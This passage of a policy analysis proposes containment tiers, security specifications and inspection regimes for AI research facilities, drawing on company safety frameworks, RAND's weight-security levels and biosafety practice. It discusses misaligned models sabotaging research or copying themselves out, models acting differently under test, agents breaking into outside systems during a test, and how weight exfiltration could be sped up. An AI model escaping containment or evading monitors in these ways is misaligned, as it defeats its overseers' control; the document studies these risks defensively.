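Above each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe enough. It no longer specifies a list of controls in advance because it found that approach too rigid. WHO made a similar change in 2020, when its laboratory manual largely replaced fixed levels with risk assessment. Both changes have a similar drawback. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

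Anthropic has also dropped its unconditional promise to pause. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, though it may pause in others. It argues that if one company stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research centre, concludes that this change is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. That may be so, but a licensing authority could hardly accept a rule that stopped applying when a competitor broke it.

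### Other companies' thresholds and Aguirre's tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, so the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing it. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels because they had no practical effect.

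Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built on Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. The latest version adds lower "tracked" levels for some risks. Frontier Risk's commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels but criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement.

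Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, starts from the system's general character. As Aguirre (2023) argues in *Keep the Future Human*, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is best understood as a combination of three properties:

- autonomy, or independence of action
- generality, or breadth of ability and learning
- intelligence, or competence at tasks.

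A chess program has plenty of the third property and almost none of the second. The Future of Life Institute (2025) proposes tiers based on these properties, with stricter standards for higher potential risk. It compares the tiers with Anthropic's levels and the five American classes of controlled drugs.

| Scheme | What it grades | Steps | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities, and in one case how people use the system | Four separate thresholds | Company policy, with recommendations for the industry |
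| OpenAI | Capability in three areas | High and Critical | Company policy, under revision |
| Google DeepMind | Capability in several areas, including weapons, hacking and manipulation | Tracked and Critical | Company policy |
| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Tiers of increasing risk | Proposal |

None of these schemes grades a research site, and most company policies don't either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that most set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law tends to apply to developers rather than research sites. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European requirements for companies that build advanced models.

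A university that received a copy of a Critical model would not be its developer and might not be a customer. It could infer from the company's threshold that the model was dangerous, but not whether its own building was good enough to contain it. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse of a deployed model only when it releases the model outside the company, so a grade for those safeguards is little help in deciding how to run an experiment inside a facility.

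Company thresholds can also depend on what competitors have done. OpenAI may relax its safeguards, under certain conditions, if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do. This approach has some precedent in biology, where regulators consider whether a pathogen is already endemic. If anyone can download a model, an escaped copy adds little danger. But a site studying a prohibited system would usually hold something unavailable elsewhere, so this argument would not apply.

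### Training compute

A regulator could assign AI systems to containment tiers by training compute, measured capability, autonomy and generality, or the planned experiment. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the simplest criterion. Developers have to plan for it, so the regulator could assign a tier before training began. It is also less open to dispute than a judgement about danger, although inspectors would need the developer's records to check it.

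Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. A top containment tier that started at the same figure could exclude a very capable, efficiently trained model and include an older, weaker one that was trained inefficiently.

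Effective compute is meant to correct for better algorithms. If a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations and its methods are four times as efficient as the old ones, the effective compute is 2 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. But Anthropic estimated effective compute by tracking how well its models performed, so the corrected figure partly measures capability.

Training compute is more useful for deciding when to test a system than for assigning its tier. A large planned training run could trigger testing, and the results would determine the tier.

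### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do most closely resembles how biologists grade an organism. OpenAI starts with automated tests and, if it needs more evidence, brings in experts or outside evaluators. It tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

Assigning a tier based on test results can work well when the danger is easy to demonstrate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company graded Astra, which it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. That result was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the answers in training and because a perfect score doesn't show how much further its ability goes. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On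 this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

Biological risk has been much harder to assess. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because a model that knows how to do something may not be able to help an untrained person do it in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

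Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature, so equal gains on a benchmark may correspond to very unequal gains in ability.

Regulators could define tiers by concrete feats, such as whether a model can break into a hardened system unaided. Such tiers don't require a scale that measures how far a model is from a threshold. Anthropic's sixfold safety margin did need something like that scale, because a margin is a distance from a threshold. Regulators should be wary of anyone who claims to know how far below a tier's threshold a model is.

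A model may also be dangerous in one area and harmless in another. The obvious rule is to base its tier on its highest grade, as OpenAI in effect does when it applies its strictest controls to Astra because of hacking alone. It would be sensible to record the type of hazard next to the tier, because the choice of precautions depends on the hazard and the tier alone doesn't show it. BSL-3's protection against airborne infection adds little for HIV, and cutting off the internet may do little about a model whose main danger is the advice it gives users.

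### Autonomy and generality

An assessor can use Aguirre's three properties without foreseeing each route to disaster. Tests limited to hacking and biological weapons will miss a danger that nobody has thought of, but a capable system that can pursue many kinds of goals on its own is worrying whatever its goal. The properties also describe general autonomous AI, the subject of a likely prohibition, better than a list of weapons does.

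The three properties are less useful for sorting systems within that category. The leading companies already sell general-purpose models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. A scheme that gave its top grade to any system with all three properties might put an ordinary office assistant in the same tier as the most dangerous model in existence. It could also give too low a grade to a specialised system for designing viruses, because that system has little generality and acts only when instructed.

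There is no agreed test for any of the three either. Autonomy is particularly hard to test because it depends on the software around the model. The same weights can answer one question at a time, or they can work for hours if a fairly simple program feeds the answers back in.

### The planned experiment

The fourth approach is to grade the work the researchers intend to do. American biosafety officers do this when they send a blood sample and a flask of growing virus to different rooms, even if both contain the same virus. For AI, the equivalent questions would be what the model can act on, what task it has, and whether the researchers plan to train it further.

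An accident in the summer of 2026 shows why the task matters. During an OpenAI test in which AI agents tried to exploit software flaws, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical, and Astra was not involved. A facility that considered only the model's grade would have contained this test no more strictly than an experiment on how the model writes poetry.

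OpenAI has since moved towards grading the work as well as the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out rules that combine the two:

- Anything that involves Astra or a specialised cyber model needs the strictest security, and so does any other cyber-related work, even with a less capable model.
- Models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, need extra monitoring during evaluations with tools and during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
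- Astra needs that monitoring whenever it uses tools.

These are OpenAI's internal rules, and the company was still moving much of its work to the new standard when it published them. But they resemble a biosafety risk assessment more closely than a threshold for models does.

Grading by experiment relies on an honest and complete description of the plan, and a model may do things that the plan did not include. It also invites circular reasoning, because a researcher could justify a low tier by pointing out that the network is isolated, when the tier is supposed to determine whether the network must be isolated. The grade should reflect what could happen if the isolation failed, just as keeping a virus in a cabinet does not make the virus harmless.

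### One model under all four rules

Suppose a regulator uses four tiers, from Tier 1, where an escape or theft could do little harm, to Tier 4, where it could be catastrophic. The tiers, cut-offs and model in this example are invented.

Training the model took 6 × 10^25 operations. In the first experiment, researchers type questions about computer security and read the answers, and the model can't run programs. It can write an attack on a well-known flaw, but a person would have to carry it out. In the second experiment, the researchers connect the same model to the internet and add software that lets it run code, look at the results and try again. Like Astra, it can now find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without help.

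The regulator applies the four rules as follows:

- **Compute:** Tier 3 covers models trained with 10^25 to 10^26 operations, and Tier 4 anything above that.
- **Measured capability:** a model that can write attacks on known flaws is in Tier 3. One that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems is in Tier 4.
- **Autonomy and generality:** every system starts in Tier 1 and moves up one tier for each of Aguirre's three properties that it has to a high degree.
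- **Planned experiment:** the tier depends on the worst that the model could plausibly do during the work.

| Rule | Model alone | With tools and network access |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Tier 3 | Tier 3 |
| Measured capability, tested as used | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
| Autonomy and generality | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
| Planned experiment | Tier 2 | Tier 4 |

Adding tools to a model requires no training, so a tier based on training compute stays the same. The capability grade rises because the model can now do something it could not do before. Under Aguirre's properties, the model was already general and intelligent, and the tools add autonomy. The assessment changes most when it is based on the planned experiment. Without tools, the worst the model can plausibly do is mislead the people reading its answers or give them something harmful, whereas with tools it can attack strangers' computers.

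The low grades in the first column are sensible for conversations with the model, but protecting its weights at those grades would be dangerous, because a thief who copied the model during the first experiment could add tools and have the Tier 4 system. This is why companies test a model with tools even if they plan to release it without them. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model".

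The best solution is probably to give two grades. The first, for the weights, would depend on what they could do with the best available tools and would determine how well the site had to guard them. In this example it would be Tier 4 throughout. The second, for each experiment, would determine what other precautions the researchers needed. It would be Tier 2 for the conversation and Tier 4 for the hacking test. Anthropic's original policy similarly separated containment measures from deployment measures. Biologists have less need for two grades, because a stolen vial is much the same hazard whichever experiment it came from.

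### Grading a system before anyone knows what it can do

A virologist usually knows which virus is in the flask before starting work, but an AI developer discovers much of what a model can do only after training it. In a statement for the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, Anthropic compared AI development to a car industry in which each new car might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. Anthropic also noted in its first policy that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built.

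The usual proposal is to assign an unfamiliar system to a high tier until evidence supports a lower one, as biosafety rules do with some unfamiliar organisms. OpenAI in effect did this with its model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. The full assessment took until 1 September and confirmed that Astra was Critical. If OpenAI had waited for that result, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under the rules for a less dangerous one.

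But the provisional grade came only after early tests of a model that already existed. A containment facility would need a grade before training started, because a model can run code and use tools during training. Biologists would base the grade on the nearest known relative. Astra's nearest relative was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had graded High, so this method would have put Astra one grade too low.

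A safer rule would be to start each major new model one tier above its most capable predecessor and move it down when the tests allow. This would be a considerable burden, since every ambitious project would begin at a site that might be stricter than it needs. Small updates could be exempt. OpenAI already assumes that a model adapted from one below its High threshold does not usually need additional safeguards, unless there is reason to expect a large jump in ability. Planned compute would be a reasonable way to distinguish major new models from small updates.

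Provisionally assigning a system to a high tier solves the problem of not knowing which tier it belongs in, but it can't show that the highest tier is adequate. Someone who puts an unknown virus in a BSL-4 laboratory can be fairly confident that it will not get through two HEPA filters, because engineers know how particles like viruses behave. But designers of an AI facility would have to guess how a system more capable than any they had tested might escape.

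Moving a system to a lower tier is also difficult because it requires confidence that a capability is absent. In a February update, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A model may also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, so good test results would justify only a cautious reduction in tier.

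### Regrading a system that changes

A frozen pathogen sample changes little in storage and model weights do not change at all, but people may find ways to do more with the weights. Someone might train the model further, connect it to new tools or invent a better way of prompting it. OpenAI therefore treats any single test of a leading model as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The natural reply is to repeat the assessment after a change, as laboratories do when they alter a procedure, and the companies' policies all have some version of this rule:

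- OpenAI reassesses a model after a significant change in how people can use it, such as the addition of major features or the release of its weights, if the change makes the previous assessment unreliable.
- Google DeepMind first checks whether a new version is meaningfully more capable. It repeats the full assessment if the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model acceptable.
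- Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from further training.

Testing more often is not always better. Anthropic originally set the second interval at three months, but found that this made its staff rush tests they could have done more thoroughly. It once missed the deadline by three days because its staff were improving their methods.

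A company with millions of customers can't control everything they connect to its model, but a containment facility could forbid any new tool or training run until someone had regraded the system. This rule would cover changes made by the facility's own researchers, but not techniques published elsewhere that could make the stored weights more dangerous. The facility would therefore also have to follow outside research and regrade systems at fixed intervals, even if its own records showed no changes.

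## What an AI containment facility would need at each tier, and how it could be tested

A containment tier is useful to a builder only if it comes with a specification. Detailed guidance exists on protecting model weights from theft, but there is much less on stopping an AI system inside the facility from causing harm outside it, so anyone who writes a full specification has to invent part of it.

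### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels (SLs) for model weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log who opens them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops; have outsiders test the defences |
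| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restrict how even authorised staff can reach the weights, and who can copy them |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Limit in hardware how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network completely; post armed guards; let nobody work alone |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. The experts helped rate how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. Eight of the methods were probably beyond everyone except state groups, so defences against them are needed only at SL4 and SL5.

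Unlike biosafety levels, which depend on the organism and the work, RAND's security levels depend on who might try to steal the model. RAND does not say which models need which level, so a regulator would have to decide, for example, whether a Tier 4 model needs SL5.

RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed. Testers check each layer separately, and if one fails, they count the whole system as failed. Biosafety technicians similarly test two HEPA filters one at a time.

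The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so an inspector could not enforce them as they stand.

### Work on SL5 since 2024

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

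In the group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It adds requirements to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

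The design has an outer zone and inner zones called weight enclaves. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world, although it can join several sites through encrypted lines. The enclaves hold the model weights and the machines that use them directly. Each enclave is in a single building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Only code that has passed tests and carries a cryptographic signature can run there. The rooms follow construction rules for American intelligence facilities, with no wireless devices and with interlocking entrance doors much like those of a BSL-4 anteroom.

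RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes, more optimistically than RAND's 2024 report, that SL5 sites can be built today with proven technology, but only for running models that are already trained. The design relies on data diodes, which let data through in one direction only. Because the software is fixed and physical access is restricted, RAND recommends such sites mainly for national security and emergency response. Researchers probably could not use one to retrain a dangerous model or give it new tools.

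Even if the technology is proven, it is also unclear who would pay for it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies have too little incentive to reach SL5, since each extra layer costs more and much of the benefit goes to society. It also argues that only governments have the necessary powers and secure sites.

Official standards are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers threats to the computers in AI data centres and leaves the building, power supply and staff to other work. NIST held a workshop in July whose agenda included a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026), so the first formal standard may be for a middle level. The IAPS policy report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a similar order, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against states.

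### What the security levels leave out

RAND's levels cover theft by outsiders and, from SL3 up, by insiders. RAND deliberately left out tampering with a model, misuse by people with legitimate access, and what to do after a theft. Its list of attackers does not include the model itself.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the building. They expect defences against hostile states to cover much of this threat, but leave specific measures to later versions.

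*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 AI developers. It found that measures against losing control of a system were badly underdeveloped, and that companies typically described open research questions instead.

Stelling and colleagues define containment measures as security controls against theft or against a model copying itself out. An AI containment facility also has to contain the system's effects. The harm in the Hugging Face break-in did not depend on any weights leaving OpenAI, so even perfect security for a site's weights would not rule out a similar accident.

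### An illustrative specification for four tiers

The two tables below are illustrative, and no government or standards body has adopted them. They use the four tiers from the earlier example, with Tier 4 for the most dangerous systems. Each tier keeps the requirements of the tier below unless it replaces them with stricter ones.

Each entry's formatting shows its source. **Bold** entries are based on controls in NIST SP 800-53, a published standard. *Italic* entries are based on RAND's levels or the SL5 draft, which are only proposals. Entries in plain text are invented or adapted from biosafety.

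| Tier | Networks | Hardware and power | People | Copying of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Ordinary office network with a firewall* | Ordinary computers | *Basic security training* | *Encrypted storage and a log of who opens the weights* |
| 2 | Experiments can reach only approved internet addresses | *Servers in a guarded data centre* | *Regular security training* | *No copies on laptops; regular searches for stray copies* |
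| 3 | No internet access; *hardware limit on outbound data* | *Machines used for nothing else*; manual power cut-off | *Background checks*; **a programme to detect insider threats** | **Two people must authorise each copy**; *at most 20 people can make one* |
| 4 | *No outside connections*; **weights isolated in an inner network** | *Chips that keep weights encrypted outside the processor*; separate power for safety systems | **No unescorted entry without clearance**; *always two people present* | *Large transfers only on encrypted physical media* |

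| Tier | Release of outputs | Shutdown | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrestricted | The researcher can stop the program | Internal log |
| 2 | Automatic checks for dangerous content | Someone other than the researcher can also stop it | *Severe breaches reported to the police* |
| 3 | **Human review of flagged material** | The run stops automatically if monitoring fails | Regulator told within 24 hours of any escape or unauthorised copy |
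| 4 | *Several people approve every release* | The run stops if any barrier fails | Regulator told of every barrier failure, even if another barrier held |

The bold entries are only partly specified, because NIST's text often names a type of control and leaves the details to the organisation. For example, its control on data theft requires regular tests but lets each organisation choose how often to run them. The choice to start a control at Tier 3 or Tier 4 is also illustrative.

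The shutdown entries have the weakest basis. The SL5 draft has no chapter on shutdown or incident response, although NIST's full catalogue includes general controls for cutting power in an emergency and reporting incidents. The 24-hour deadline and the duty to report failures that another barrier caught come from NIH's proposed rules for BSL-3 and BSL-4.

A site would use both grades proposed earlier. For example, if researchers only wanted to question a Tier 4 model, which is Tier 2 work, the weights would stay in a Tier 4 enclave with Tier 4 staff rules. The answers could leave after automatic checks, but only through the enclave's slow outbound link.

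The comparison with biology is most misleading when it comes to power. A BSL-4 laboratory needs backup power for its fans because containment weakens when they stop. An AI system can't do anything without power, so cutting the supply to its chips makes the site safer. The locks, alarms and monitoring still need backup power, since a thief could steal the stored weights during an outage. A Tier 4 site should therefore have separate circuits, with batteries for the safety systems and none for the AI chips.

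### Turning the requirements into tests

An instruction to "isolate the network" is too vague for an inspector to check. A test of an AI facility could be modeled on the BSL-4 ventilation tests, with a measurable limit, a failure that staff cause deliberately, a criterion for passing, and a list of changes that require a new test. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Requirement | Limit | Failure that staff cause | To pass | Test again after |
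|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow outbound link | 12 kilobits a second | The software that manages traffic crashes | The link stays within the limit or goes dead | A change to the link or a different model |
| Monitoring | No more than 10 seconds without it | Someone unplugs the monitoring computer | Every run stops within 10 seconds | An update to the monitor, or a new tool for the AI system |
| Power cut-off | All AI chips off within 30 seconds | The site's control network goes down | Staff cut the power by hand, and meters confirm it | New machines or batteries |
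| Safe restart | Nothing restarts without two approvals | Mains power fails and then returns | Runs and outbound links stay off until two people approve | A change to the power supply or start-up software |
| Copy control | No unauthorised copies | One person tries to copy a dummy file alone | The attempt fails and sets off an alarm | New storage or a change to access rights |

A network link that goes dead passes the test because nothing gets out, just as a BSL-3 laboratory without a backup fan can pass if its airflow stops. The restart test is needed because machines, like laboratory fans, may come back on in the wrong order. If the AI system and its network connection start before the monitor, the system runs unmonitored until the monitor starts, even though every component works.

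Automatic shutdown matters partly because people may hesitate to shut a system down themselves. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that stopping to deal with an incident wastes expensive computing time. It also warns that monitoring methods from ordinary office systems may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre. A site should therefore test its monitor at full load, since one that works on an idle system might miss most of the activity on a busy one.

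The tests should also include attempts to get data out. At SL4, RAND recommends placing software inside the protected area that continually tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. It also recommends having a team start from the machine that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out. Both tests can use a harmless file in place of the real weights.

Testers of a chemical shower can choose a substitute organism at least as hardy as the real pathogen, but testers at an AI facility could not guarantee that their software and experts were as skilled as the contained system. If those testers failed to get a file out, the test would show only that the barrier stops attackers of their skill.

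### How long it takes to copy a model

The outbound link is the easiest barrier to put a number on. The time needed to copy a model is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so:

- at 10 gigabits a second, 8,000,000,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes
- at 1 megabit a second, 8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

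A theft that takes 13 minutes could be over before anyone reads the first alarm, while one that takes 93 days gives the site many chances to notice. The limit on data speed should be physical, such as a cable or device that can't carry data any faster, so that it holds even if an attacker controls all the software.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte, however. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with each weight stored in only 4 bits, which would cut a 16-bit file to a quarter of its size. RAND adds that for some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together these reductions leave 62.5 gigabytes, which would take less than six days to send at 1 megabit a second. RAND advises sites to assume that a model's useful size is no more than a tenth of its actual size.

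RAND also gives example limits, which it presents as starting points. The table applies them to the same one-terabyte model.

| Limit | Average speed | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for 62.5 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 6 days |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month | 152 kilobits a second | 20 months | 5 weeks |
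| SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 13 kilobits a second | 20 years | 15 months |
| SL3: 1% of the weights a year | 2.5 kilobits a second | 100 years | 6 years |

RAND's limits apply to different things at different security levels, so they seem to get looser as the level rises. The SL3 limit covers only one of several permitted ways of working with the weights, while the SL4 limit covers every network connection. An SL5 site must also meet the SL4 limit. The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month includes discs and papers that people carry out of the isolated network, and several people must approve each release. Even so, that allowance adds up to 60% of this model in a year. A model would have to be 12 terabytes for the yearly total to be only 5% of it.

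A data-rate limit, like a leak test on a BSL-4 room, means little unless the conditions of measurement are stated. An average of 13 kilobits a second over a month allows about 4 gigabytes in total, all of which a fast link could send in a little over three seconds. The units matter too. RAND describes 400 kilobytes an hour as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 111 bytes, or 890 bits, per second. The same mistake in a licence could make its limit eight times too strict or too loose.

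### What a slow link does not catch

A link at 1 megabit a second can carry almost 11 gigabytes a day, or more than 3 million pages of plain text. Even the SL4 limit allows about 45,000 pages a day for this model. Instructions for making a weapon, or a program that attacks other computers, could fit into a tiny fraction of that. Slowing the link therefore helps protect the weights, which are very large, but does little to stop small, dangerous files from getting out.

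Thiergart and colleagues state that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that otherwise a site needs different controls. RAND also warns that limiting transfer speed may become impractical if much smaller models become dangerous. A 10-gigabyte model would take only 22 hours to copy at 1 megabit a second.

The methods used to build a model are smaller still. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that such knowledge can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. It is also valuable, because better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. The paper's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This would be awkward at a research site, where people may need to understand the whole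 system to study it safely.

The link limit does not stop someone from carrying data out on a storage drive, so the specification also needs rules on people and copying.

### Copying leaves nothing missing

A laboratory that counts its vials may notice a theft, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. The consequences may also be harder to reverse. An escaped virus can multiply too, but doctors can isolate patients and may be able to vaccinate others. Stolen weights can run on any suitable computers, and in 2024 RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words.

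A facility could keep the weights inside devices that can run the model but can't release a readable copy. RAND recommends such devices at SL5, and inspectors could count them as they would count vials in a biosafety lab. Confidential computing, a related technique, uses hardware to protect data while a chip processes it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, and Anthropic has published design principles for using it to protect models and users' data.

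The hardware is not yet good enough for SL5, though. According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial AI chips still have gaps, and their makers do not claim to protect them against physical attack. New chip features take years to develop. Devices at a containment site also cannot account for copies of the model that the developer kept, so a licence would have to cover those too.

### Results have to get out

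A containment facility exists to produce knowledge, so its outputs have to leave. If the limits on what leaves are too strict, researchers will either learn little or look for ways around them. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outbound data. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would seriously damage the work without stopping thieves.

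Much of the analysis could happen inside the facility. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites combine results before sending them out, or remove the model's working notes and release only its answers. This should be easier for a research site than for a company with millions of customers. Researchers studying how often a model deceives its users might need to release only a few tables and a description of the method.

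Safety research may still suffer more than other work. RAND notes that popular software for studying a model's internal workings needs full access to the weights, which breaks RAND's SL3 rules unless researchers use an isolated network. The SL5 draft puts this research inside the weight enclaves, where nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers who revise a program every few minutes would have to get each version tested and signed before running it.

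Human reviewers can check an output such as a table of results, but they may not recognise a danger in a long program or a new scientific method, especially if the model is more capable in the subject than they are. The safest rule is probably to keep such material inside the facility until someone can explain it, even if some useful discoveries never leave.

### The system may respond to its barriers

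Unlike a virus, an AI system might learn how its containment facility works and change its behavior in response. Passing a test would therefore be weaker evidence of containment for an AI facility than for a biological filter.

The best reply is to rely on barriers whose performance does not depend on the system's behaviour. A cable that can carry only 12 kilobits a second has the same limit whatever the system does, and a chip without power can't run anything. RAND reaches a similar conclusion about human attackers. At SL4, it no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and calls for protection built into specialised hardware. The hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra strengthens the case against relying on software.

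Staff are part of the barrier at every tier, because hardware cannot stop a system from giving researchers bad advice. Requiring two people for important decisions helps if one of them is careless or dishonest, but it helps less if the system has misled both. Engineers can measure how fast data leaves an enclave, but nobody has a comparably simple test of whether the people reading that data are making sound decisions.

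### Nobody has agreed on an acceptable leak rate

RAND calls for more research before anyone sets a limit, and the SL5 draft doesn't specify one. Without an agreed limit, an inspector can measure a link precisely but can't tell whether it should pass.

Limits on air leakage from BSL-4 rooms differ enormously, but laboratories still test their rooms because a stated limit lets them find faults and compare results from year to year. An AI regulator could likewise choose a provisional number, publish the assumptions behind it and revise it later.

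For AI, nobody knows how leakage relates to harm. RAND is unsure whether a thief could do anything useful with 1% of a model's weights, whereas a single page of the model's output could be disastrous. Regulators would normally set a limit on leakage by working back from the amount of risk they are willing to accept. But all 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning.

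A more practical method would be to base the permitted rate on what the research needs. The rate would start at zero, and a site would have to justify each increase by showing what it needed to send out and why it could not do the analysis inside. This would keep leakage low without anyone having to know exactly how much is dangerous. Every request may look reasonable by itself, though, so the regulator would also need to set a fixed maximum for the whole site.

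## Who would accredit and inspect AI containment facilities

An AI containment facility would need someone to set its limits, choose its testers, read their reports and shut it down if it failed. As of December 2026, nobody does this in any country. Four kinds of organisation could do it, and each has a counterpart that already works on AI or another dangerous technology. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each would do the job.

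| Arrangement | Legal power | Competence | Independence | Access to secrets | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State licensing agency | Can refuse, suspend and fine | Would have to hire most of it | Good for private sites, poor for the state's own | By law | Taxpayers, or sites through fees |
| Government AI institute | Little of its own so far | Strong at testing models | Much the same | Mostly by agreement | Taxpayers |
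| Accredited private auditors | Only what a contract or a law gives them | Varies widely | Weak if the site chooses them | By contract | The site, or donors |
| International inspectorate | Only what a treaty gives it | Would have to borrow it from members | Good, if no member dominates | Whatever states accept | Member states |

### State agencies and the bills in Congress

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. The office can demand documents, evaluate models itself or through appointed experts, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. It also requires companies with the most capable models to secure the models and their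 physical infrastructure, which is the closest European law comes to a containment duty.

But the Act exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and it does not cover national security. A laboratory that studied a prohibited system and never sold anything might have no obligations to the AI Office.

The United States has three main AI bills but has not passed a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The last column of the table is inferred from its description of the bills.

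| Bill | Who would check | Main power | Would it reach a site that releases nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards, for internal use too | Probably, if the site counts as a developer |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release | Probably not through the approval requirement |
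| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal standards | Unclear |

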